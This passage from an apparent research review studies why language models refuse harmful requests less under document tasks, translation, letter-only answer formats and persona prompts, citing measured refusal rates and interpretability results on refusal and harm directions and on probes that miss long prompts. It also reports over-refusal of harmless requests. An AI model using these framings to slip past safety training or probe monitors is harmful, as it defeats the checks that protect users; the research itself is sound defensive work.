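Here $s(y)$ is −1.5 for an unsafe response and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The value $v(q_t)$ is 1 if query $q_t$ is safe and −3.5 if unsafe. The table shows unsafe response rates for the 7-billion Qwen agent on StrongReject and on the Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark, one of the collections An and colleagues used.

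| Agent | Red-Teaming Resistance | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% |
| The same agent, unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| The same agent, unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| SafeSearch without the reward for queries | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Reward only for a safe final response | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe documents made little difference, so most of the harm did not depend on harmful text entering the prompt. Rewarding safe final responses was enough to restore safety. The reward for queries mattered mainly when training also rewarded helpfulness, which encouraged the agent to search.

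The agent had the same instructions to search and answer before and after this training, so they don't make unsafe responses inevitable. A model can learn to treat harmful requests as an exception within the task. This fits the view that document tasks weaken refusal because safety training left them out, but it is also compatible with the other explanations.

The trained agent also searched far less often, on 21.8% of the Red-Teaming Resistance requests, down from 72.8%, and on 4.9% of those in StrongReject, down from 68.6%. Much of its safety could therefore come from declining before it read any documents. But it gave an unsafe response after a search to at most 2.2% of all Red-Teaming Resistance requests, so at least 90% of its responses after a search were safe. The requests it searched on may have been milder than the others.

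The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied the safety reward and judged the final test. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the unsafe response rate fell from 34.5% to 7.2% on the first test and from 40.6% to 5.9% on the second. The training also raised the agent's refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful to 12.1%, compared with 5.4% for the untrained agent and 1.0% for the agent trained only for correct answers.

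Nor do these figures measure refusal itself, since the reward favoured safe, helpful alternatives over a bare refusal.

A study by Nawal and colleagues suggests that safety training without any tools can also carry over to agents. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless examples. In three of the models, this reduced the share of harmful requests for which the agent fetched a page by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the agents still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The training disrupted ordinary tool use in the other four, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. With only one training run per model, these findings are preliminary.

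### The same harmful text under different tasks

No published study appears to have measured how refusals change when only the task varies and the harmful request and harmless documents stay the same. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it pairs harmful documents with harmless tasks. It gave nine models the same 1,357 harmful texts with nine different instructions. OpenAI's moderation model judged whether each response was harmful, and a separate score from 1 to 5 measured how closely the harmful responses followed the supplied text.

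| Task | Harmful responses, average of nine models | Harmful responses, Qwen3 | Closeness to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | 51.2% | 95.6% | 4.9 |
| Summarising | 40.0% | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Explaining | 35.2% | 77.2% | 4.9 |
| Polishing the wording | 31.9% | 41.6% | 4.9 |
| Writing something new on the topic | 7.1% | 0.4% | 3.2 |

We can learn little about refusal from most of the contrast between translating and writing something new, because a model writing a new piece on a harmful topic can leave out the harmful part without declining anything. It can't do that in a faithful translation of a harmful text, which is itself harmful.

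Translating and polishing are a better pair to compare because both reproduce nearly the whole text. Qwen3 gave harmful responses more than twice as often when translating than when polishing. This suggests that the instruction affects how readily a model processes harmful material, as task framing predicts. But the gap could also arise because polishing softens the wording, or because the judge treats a translation into Chinese differently from English text.

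The effect also depends heavily on the model. Averaged over the nine tasks, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses 4.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the much newer GPT-5.2. As in the Ottawa test, some models seem to keep refusing even when instructed to work from a document.

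## Answer formats that keep refusal from forming

Experiments on agents mostly compare finished responses, so they give little information about when an instruction takes effect inside a model. To study this, Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the same hazardous questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and took measurements at each layer. In Llama, refusal barely began to form when the prompt required a single-letter answer. The prompts were short and had no documents, so the study shows the effect of an instruction without a long context.

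### One set of questions in two forms

The questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team made an open-ended form by removing the options and rewording 830 questions that depended on them.

Llama responded to each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times, and responses counted as refusals if they matched a phrase list. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%, so the evidence on refusal comes from a small part of the test. For Llama, the most informative questions are those it refused at least six times out of ten.

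The models almost never refused even these questions in multiple-choice form. They were also about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse as on questions they never refused. Llama therefore had the information needed to answer many of the questions it had refused.

### A forecast from each layer

A model normally turns only its last layer's vector into next-token probabilities. The tuned lens is a tool that makes a similar forecast from every layer. If $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$, the forecast for token $y$ is

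$$p^{(\ell)}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f\big(A_\ell h^{(\ell)}(x) + b_\ell\big)\Big)_y.$$

The matrix $W_U$ and the rescaling step $\mathrm{LN}_f$ are the ones the model uses after its last layer. Researchers fit a correction for each layer, given by $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the forecast as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the correction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens greatly underestimates common tokens in early layers, whereas the tuned lens matches their final average probability. This matters here because Epifantsev and colleagues used a very common token, "I", as a stand-in for refusal. That token opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other open-ended responses.

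With multiple-choice prompts, Llama's forecast for the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. The jump looked the same for questions Llama usually refused and questions it never refused, and the forecast for "I" stayed near zero throughout. With open-ended prompts, the forecast for "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose further for the questions Llama usually refused. Qwen showed a similar contrast in later layers, with the letter settling at layers 22 to 25 and refusal building up between layers 16 and 35.

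The team fitted a separate lens for each format, which makes the flat forecast for "I" less informative. Multiple-choice prompts nearly always end in a letter as the final output, so a lens fitted to them can learn to favour letters whatever the vector contains. The jump in the forecast for the correct letter is more reliable evidence, because the lens needs information from the vector to pick the right one of the four.

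### Readings along the refusal direction

For the second measurement, which does not use the lens, Epifantsev and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in a separate set, BeaverTails. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the vector for each WMDP question. The table gives the results for Llama at layer 11, where the direction was clearest. The last column places each value on a scale from the benign prompts to the harmful reference prompts.

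| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction | Position on the scale (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.03 | 0% |
| Usually refused questions, multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 | 2–3% |
| The same questions, open-ended form | 0.11–0.12 | 26–29% |
| Harmful reference | 0.34 | 100% |

In multiple-choice form, these questions look almost like benign prompts. Even in open-ended form, they are only about a quarter of the way from the benign reference to the harmful one, perhaps because the direction came from a different kind of prompt.

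A cosine also depends on the rest of the vector. If the options and the format instruction add a lot in other directions, the cosine falls even when the component along the refusal direction stays the same. Comparing that component on its own would show whether it actually shrinks.

The results for Qwen are much weaker. At layer 16 its cosines were close to zero in both formats, and the two groups of refused questions were small (40 and 27). Epifantsev and colleagues treat these results as suggestive.

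They conclude that the quick choice of a letter pre-empts refusal, but the order of the layers in Llama does not fit this conclusion well. The cosine is already low at layer 11, several layers before the letter settles, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones for the same prompt. It seems more likely that the instruction changes how the model processes the question, which both weakens refusal and leads to a letter.

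### The instruction to reply with a letter

A multiple-choice prompt includes a list of options and an instruction about the reply, and either could weaken refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues separated the two effects using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Every prompt had the question, the four options and a cue for the answer. Some prompts added a sentence saying the question was multiple-choice, and others also told the model to reply only with a letter.

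Llama gave "I" a probability of about 0.5 as the first token when the prompt contained only the question and options. The sentence about multiple choice left that probability between about 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction to reply with a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings gave similar results, and the instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message. Qwen also chose a letter only when the prompt included this instruction.

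This is the best evidence so far that an instruction alone can weaken refusal. The prompts differed by a sentence or two, so length, dilution and a lack of long prompts in safety training cannot explain the fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The training-distribution explanation could still hold if safety training lacked multiple-choice questions, but it would then be hard to distinguish from task framing.

The first-token explanation fits part of the result, since the instruction doesn't allow the response to open with a refusal. But the low cosine similarity at layer 11 suggests that the change begins before the model computes its first token, which the strong form of the explanation doesn't account for.

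Multiple-choice and open-ended requests may also differ in how harmful they are. Answering with a letter adds little to the options the user already has, while an open-ended answer supplies the information itself. Llama may therefore refuse the multiple-choice form less often partly because answering it does less harm. This doesn't apply to documents in the same way, because an answer based on documents can contain a full harmful explanation.

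A short, fixed answer doesn't always prevent refusal, either. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to label the sentiment of sensitive texts as positive, negative or neutral. The model declined 13 of 47 requests (28%), although the task was harmless and needed only a one-word answer. It declined at most 1.6% of the harmless requests to tag parts of speech or shuffle words. The tasks did not all use the same texts, but the gap suggests that the kind of task matters, not just how restricted the answer is.

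### Removing the heads that favour a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in Llama by removing attention heads. They ranked the heads by how much each added directly to the scores for the four letters, then replaced the outputs of up to ten of the top heads with zero or with their averages on open-ended questions.

Removing ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65, and raised the probability of "I" from about 0.008 to 0.05. Removing ten random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

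The rise is about sixfold, but the model would still open with "I" only one time in twenty, compared with about half the time when it had the options and no format instruction. The rise also doesn't show that the letters were masking a tendency to refuse. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the scores of all four letters raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the letters together had a probability of 97% before the removal, and all four fell in the same proportion as the correct one. The remaining tokens would then rise from 3% to about 19%, and "I" would go from 0.008 to 0.05 even if its own score never changed. Removing random heads is a poor control for this because it doesn't lower the letters' scores. A better control would be to check whether "I" rises more than other common openings, such as "The".

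Another difficulty is that the heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't be the reason for the low cosine at layer 11. The ranking also counts only direct effects on the output. As *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, this kind of score misses heads whose output favours the answer only after a later layer transforms it. If earlier heads carry the instruction's effect on refusal, this test would probably not find them.

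It is also unclear which instruction the prompts in this test contained. According to the paper's appendix, they contained a general instruction to answer accurately, not the instruction to give only a letter. Yet Llama's starting probabilities look like those of a model given the letter instruction. Removing the heads did not bring refusal back when that instruction was definitely present, nor did it in Qwen. The head test therefore adds little to the stronger evidence from changing the instruction.

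### From a forced letter to an answer from documents

An instruction to answer from documents restricts the response much less than an instruction to reply with one letter. The response can still open with a refusal and the reasons for it, or state that the documents lack the information. We therefore expect this instruction to reduce refusal less, but we can't infer the size of the effect from the multiple-choice results.

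Looser instructions can still have a large effect. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models will write arguments that contain deliberate fallacies. Models refused nearly always when the request was direct and almost never when it presented the task as coaching. The choice of claim mattered much less, with average refusal rates ranging from 19.3% to 30.3% across 80 claims. But coaching also gives the request a more acceptable purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task as the letter instruction does.

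Nawal and colleagues kept the retrieved web page fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They scored responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance) and averaged the scores over eight models. The average was 2.66 when the model had to fetch the page and answer the harmful request in one step, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the request. The arrangement of the task seems to matter a little even when the page is the same, though these scores are for finished responses.

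No published study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer measurements on the same harmful questions with and without documents. The closest studies lack the necessary cases. In their 2025 study of retrieved passages, Maskey and colleagues recorded internal vectors to correct needless refusals of harmless questions. They also averaged the vectors over the response, so their data do not show what happened before the model began to write. The 2026 study of several tasks includes question answering with retrieved text, but its main analysis has only three refusals of harmful prompts in that task.

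Maskey and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful prompts in different tasks pointed in broadly similar directions in Llama, so a refusal direction taken from bare questions might still work when documents are added. But the vectors grouped by task, most strongly at layer 12, next to the layer where Epifantsev and colleagues took their measurement. A lower cosine with the refusal direction when documents are present could therefore reflect a change of task as well as a loss of refusal.

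*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a direction for declining through lack of knowledge with one for declining on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made models decline more often. In a matched pair of prompts, the knowledge direction led to more explanations about missing knowledge, and the safety direction led to more about safety. A researcher testing the effect of added documents would need to measure both directions, because a model about to say it doesn't know the answer might otherwise look as if it were about to refuse on safety grounds.

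The most useful experiment would ask the same harmful questions in three conditions: alone, with documents but no instruction to use them, and with documents and an instruction to answer from them. If the reading at layer 11 fell only in the last condition, documents would weaken refusal much as the letter instruction does. If it also fell when documents were present without the instruction, the instruction could not be the main cause. The tuned lens would need the same correction in all three conditions, so that differences in fitting could not produce differences in the forecast.

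### Conversations that move a model away from its default persona

Harmless conversation can also change a model's behaviour without documents or format instructions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations move three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) away from their default persona, the helpful assistant character that their developers train them to adopt.

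To measure the persona, they had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same questions in its default persona. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response. If $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the default persona and $\bar h_r$ the average for role $r$, the assistant axis is

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,$$

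where the sum covers the $R$ roles that the model fully adopted. The further a response's vector points along $v$, the closer the model is to its default persona.

The researchers then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation.

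In a separate test, a first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and a second turn asked a harmful question. The further the first response was from the default, the more often the second was harmful (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in size). Harmful responses very rarely followed first responses near the default end. The role also mattered, since angels and demons were about equally far from the default, but demons gave more harmful responses. Because the test assigned roles, it doesn't show how much harm results from the drift in ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues offer individual cases of such harm, including one in which Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI.

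Their remedy, activation capping, stops the vector from moving too far from the default. With $v$ scaled to length one, it changes a layer's vector $h$ to

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

The formula raises the component along $v$ to the threshold $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, with $\tau = 5$, a component of 3 becomes 5 and a component of 8 stays at 8.

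Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to defeat refusal, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Without a persona, the same questions produced harmful responses at most 4.5% of the time.

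Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that the assistant axis is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B. They also showed that pushing a model towards a compliant persona in its late layers can suppress refusal. They argue that the model still computes the refusal signal but doesn't act on it. Their method partly guarantees this result, because a change in a late layer cannot affect earlier layers at the same token. In the multiple-choice study, by contrast, the signal was already weak at layer 11.

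Drift from the default persona is unlikely to explain why models refuse less when documents are added. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, well-defined tasks such as editing and technical explanation kept models near the default, and in Gemma the summariser role was close to it. After Qwen had taken on a harmful role, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the default range, and it then refused the next harmful question about half the time. If document tasks have the same effect, they should make refusal more likely.

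Longer tasks may be different. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models' personas drift during long coding sessions, in some cases almost at once, though the drift is mostly in tone and how the models describe themselves.

When measuring the axis with documents in the prompt, it would also matter where the reading is taken. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examined one conversation with Qwen 3 32B and found that capping the model's own responses had little effect on its position while it processed the user's messages. Retrieved documents usually reach the model as part of a user message, so a reading taken over them would probably be a poor measure of the persona in which the model answers.

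## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and answers

A model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Recognising harm here means only that the model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests. The low cosines for multiple-choice questions don't show which happened, because Epifantsev and colleagues measured them along the refusal direction, and a model may represent harm separately from refusal.

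If dilution is the cause, the request gets less attention, so the signal that it is harmful should weaken. Under the task-framing, training-distribution and first-token explanations, the signal should stay intact but fail to lead to refusal. An intact signal would count against dilution but wouldn't show which of the other three is right. A weak signal wouldn't prove dilution, because An and colleagues suggested that relevant documents might make a topic appear safe, which could also weaken the signal.

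*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of safety tests that use encoded prompts, points out that refusal rates can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, although the two cases call for opposite remedies. Developers need to restore the link between recognition and refusal if the model still recognises the harm, but they need more or better safety data if that recognition is degraded.

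### Two signals at two positions

Zhao and colleagues looked for the two signals in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template marker before the response. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction.

At each position, they averaged the vectors of harmful instructions that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then took the exceptions (harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused) and checked which average each was closer to. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the last marker the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused them.

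The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues computed the refusal direction in the same way at the last marker. With $\mu^l$ for an average vector at layer $l$, the two directions are

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{l} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{l,\,\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{l,\,\text{end}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}}^{l} = \mu_{\text{refused}}^{l,\,\text{marker}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}^{l,\,\text{marker}}.$$

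In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. For comparison, the vectors of refused instructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions averaged −0.14.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the vectors of harmless instructions can make a model refuse them. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Because both directions can cause refusals, this test doesn't show that they represent different things.

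Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction evidently affects the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether it declines.

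The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt. They did this because adding the refusal direction to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms largely at the template markers.

### How often the harm signal survives

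To measure recognition in a single request, Zhao and colleagues compared its vector $h^l$ at the end of the instruction with the two averages and took the mean over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l, \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{l}\big) - \cos\big(h^l, \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{l}\big)\Big].$$

A positive score means the request looks harmful internally. The table shows how often the score was positive when the model's response was wrong, and how often the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged the same harmful requests.

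| Model | Accepted harmful requests with a positive score | Accepted harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged | Refused harmless requests with a positive score (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 37.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6% | 59.4% | 8.4% |

In all three models, most of the harmful requests the model accepted still looked harmful internally. But in the two newer models, over 40% did not, so these models also often fail to refuse because they don't recognise the harm.

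The requests may explain some of these misses. The models refused nearly everything in two of the three test sets, so most of the accepted requests came from the third, Sorry-Bench, which covers a wider range of harms. Some of its requests may be milder or unlike those used to compute the averages. The threshold of zero is also a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best threshold may not be zero.

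Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful instructions while still recognising the harm. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples to accept harmful instructions, the harm scores of new harmful instructions were almost unchanged. But unlike fine-tuning, adding documents to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this result doesn't show that documents have the same effect.

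Later work on other kinds of prompt found similar results. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, report that when refusal failed, the internal contrast between matched harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its normal strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% where the response begins. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that in multi-turn conversations, directions taken from the instruction usually separated harmful from harmless cases better than directions taken from the tokens after it.

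### Where refusal takes shape in the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, followed refusal across tokens and layers. They wrote pairs of short prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in a single word. They copied the vectors at one position, over three neighbouring layers, from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused.

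Across 40 pairs, copying the vectors of the harmful word caused refusals even from early layers, as expected, since those vectors contain the word itself. Copying the vectors of the tokens just after the word had the strongest effect, in the middle layers. Copying from early layers at those positions had almost no effect, so the model must compute something at those positions that leads to refusal. The effect faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the end of the prompt. In a larger test with 160 pairs on Llama-3.2-3B, copying the vectors of just the token after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for the last token.

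Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model builds its refusal mostly in the middle of the prompt may be compatible with the finding that refusal forms at the template markers. In a short question, the token after the harmful word is often the question mark, the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. A vector copied from that token includes the signal, which the model may then turn into a refusal at later tokens. If so, the two studies agree about the positions and differ mainly in what they call the signal.

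When researchers copy one vector, all the other tokens still come from the harmless prompt, and the last token draws on those too, so the fading between the two peaks doesn't show that refusal weakens with distance. The method also shows which vectors are enough to cause refusal, but not whether refusal needs them. The prompts were short, so the study can't show whether thousands of tokens of documents would interrupt the link between the request and the response.

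### Documents before or after the request

At every layer, a token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the order of the prompt limits how documents can affect the harm signal.

Let $H$ be the harm reading at the last token of the request $q$, with an instruction $s$ at the start of the prompt and documents $D$ either after or before the request. Then

$$H(s, q, D) = H(s, q), \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad H(s, D, q) \ne H(s, q).$$

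The equality holds for documents of any length or topic, as long as the text before the request stays the same. Hu and colleagues use the same argument to explain why text added after a harmful request can't erase the signals that formed earlier.

If the request comes before the documents, the architecture prevents the documents from changing the harm reading at the request, so any loss of refusal must arise at later tokens. An intact reading is therefore not evidence for task framing in that order. The reading is informative only when the documents come first, as they do in a typical RAG prompt. A researcher who puts the request first must also take the reading at the end of the request, because the last token of the user's message belongs to a document.

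Dilution can happen at two stages. The model first combines information across the request's tokens, which builds up the harm signal, and then carries information from the request to the tokens at the end of the prompt. Documents before the request can weaken both stages, while documents after it can weaken only the second. The table gives the predictions for the simplest form of each explanation.

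| Explanation | Harm reading at the request, documents first | Refusal reading at the last marker, documents first | Refusal reading at the last marker, request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker, through the second stage only |
| Training-distribution | Little change | Weaker | Weaker, perhaps more so because bare training prompts end with the request |
| Task-framing | Little change | Weaker | About as weak, if the instruction keeps its place |
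| First-token, strong form | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Dilution alone doesn't determine which order of request and documents should lead to more refusals. Moving the request to the front should restore refusals if dilution mostly affects the first stage, but make them rarer if it mostly affects the second and the relevant heads favour nearby text. The harm reading with the documents first would show which stage is failing.

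The first stage may also affect some requests more than others. The residual stream keeps a word's own contribution, so dilution can weaken only what a token collects from other words. A request with one plainly harmful word should therefore keep most of its harm signal, while one that is harmful only because of how its words combine should lose more. For example, "kill" is harmless before "the lights" and harmful before a person's name. Researchers could test this by sorting requests into the two kinds.

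The available position results don't settle these predictions, because none of them gives separate refusal rates for the two orders. The guard models that Chen and colleagues tested found harmful items more easily at either end of a long text than further inside. This fits dilution, but the figure combines both ends, so it can't show which order is safer. *When Refusals Fail* reports that agents are sensitive to where padding is placed, but this doesn't show how often they refuse in each order. Lu and colleagues tried both orders in their LongSafety benchmark, but counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe.

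The order argument also suggests a safeguard that works under any of the explanations. A RAG system can put the request before the documents and take the harm reading at the end of the request, where the documents can't have affected it. This requires no extra run, unlike a separate guard model, but it would still miss requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful even without documents.

### Directions fitted on short prompts

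Most of this evidence comes from prompts without retrieved documents. Maskey and colleagues examined internal vectors with retrieved passages in the prompt, but they studied a direction linked to needless refusals of harmless questions, not the harm signal. The claim that documents don't impair the model's recognition of harm is therefore an inference from other settings.

A direct test would also have to show that a direction fitted on short prompts still works on long ones. There is some evidence that the refusal direction carries over between tasks. In their later study of several tasks, Maskey and colleagues removed a single direction from Llama and cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. They did not test whether the direction carries over from short prompts to long ones.

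*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, can fail badly on longer prompts. The Google DeepMind team trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on prompts with large amounts of computer code added. The harmless prompts in this test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

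| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest score in any ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

From the first probe alone, we might conclude that the added code had almost erased the harm signal. But the last probe was also trained without long prompts and missed only 3.03%, so most of the failure came from averaging. Suppose that the $m$ tokens of the request each score $a$ and the other tokens each score $b$. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the average is

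$$b + \frac{m}{n}(a-b).$$

For a 20-token request, averaging over all the prompt's tokens keeps 40% of the difference between $a$ and $b$ in a 50-token prompt, but only 0.4% in a 5,000-token prompt. This drop occurs even if the request's vectors don't change. It resembles the dilution of attention, but it happens in the researcher's measurement and not in the model.

The last probe's success is also weak evidence against dilution in the first stage. Kramár and colleagues placed the harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or before the last block. If the three positions were equally common, the probe missed at most about 9% of the requests in any one of them, so it detected most of those that came after the code. However, they chose code related to each request, so the probe may sometimes have responded to the code instead. They also didn't measure whether Gemini refused.

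A low reading can accompany a refusal even when the prompt is short and has no documents. Hu and colleagues tested a fixed direction at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms on XSTest. The direction flagged only 13.27% of plain harmful prompts, although the model gave no harmful answer to 96.9% of such prompts.

How well the harm score works also depends on the kind of text. On a collection of moderation examples, Zhao and colleagues' score for Qwen2 detected only 21.5% of the harmful sexual content. After they added a small number of similar examples, such as 50, to the harmful average, it detected 94.1%. The model's vectors therefore already contained the information, but the original average captured it poorly. Harmfulness directions also differ more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate,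 harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction.

Because of such problems, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its attempt to measure the harm signal with a probe fitted on other prompts, and reported only how the models responded.

To test the effect of documents properly, researchers would need to refit the directions on prompts that contain documents. They would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar form and give both the same documents, so that the documents' effect on the vectors mostly cancels out. Asking the model, with the documents in place, whether the request could cause harm would be simpler, but a correct answer would show only that the model can recognise the harm when asked, because the question singles out the request and sets a new task.

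Steering could then test the cause. If documents weaken the harm signal, adding the harmfulness direction at the request should restore refusals. If the signal is intact but no longer leads to refusal, adding more of it should have much less effect, while adding the refusal direction at the last markers should still restore refusals. Llama-3-8B would be a good first model to test, because the harmfulness direction reliably caused refusals in it even without documents.
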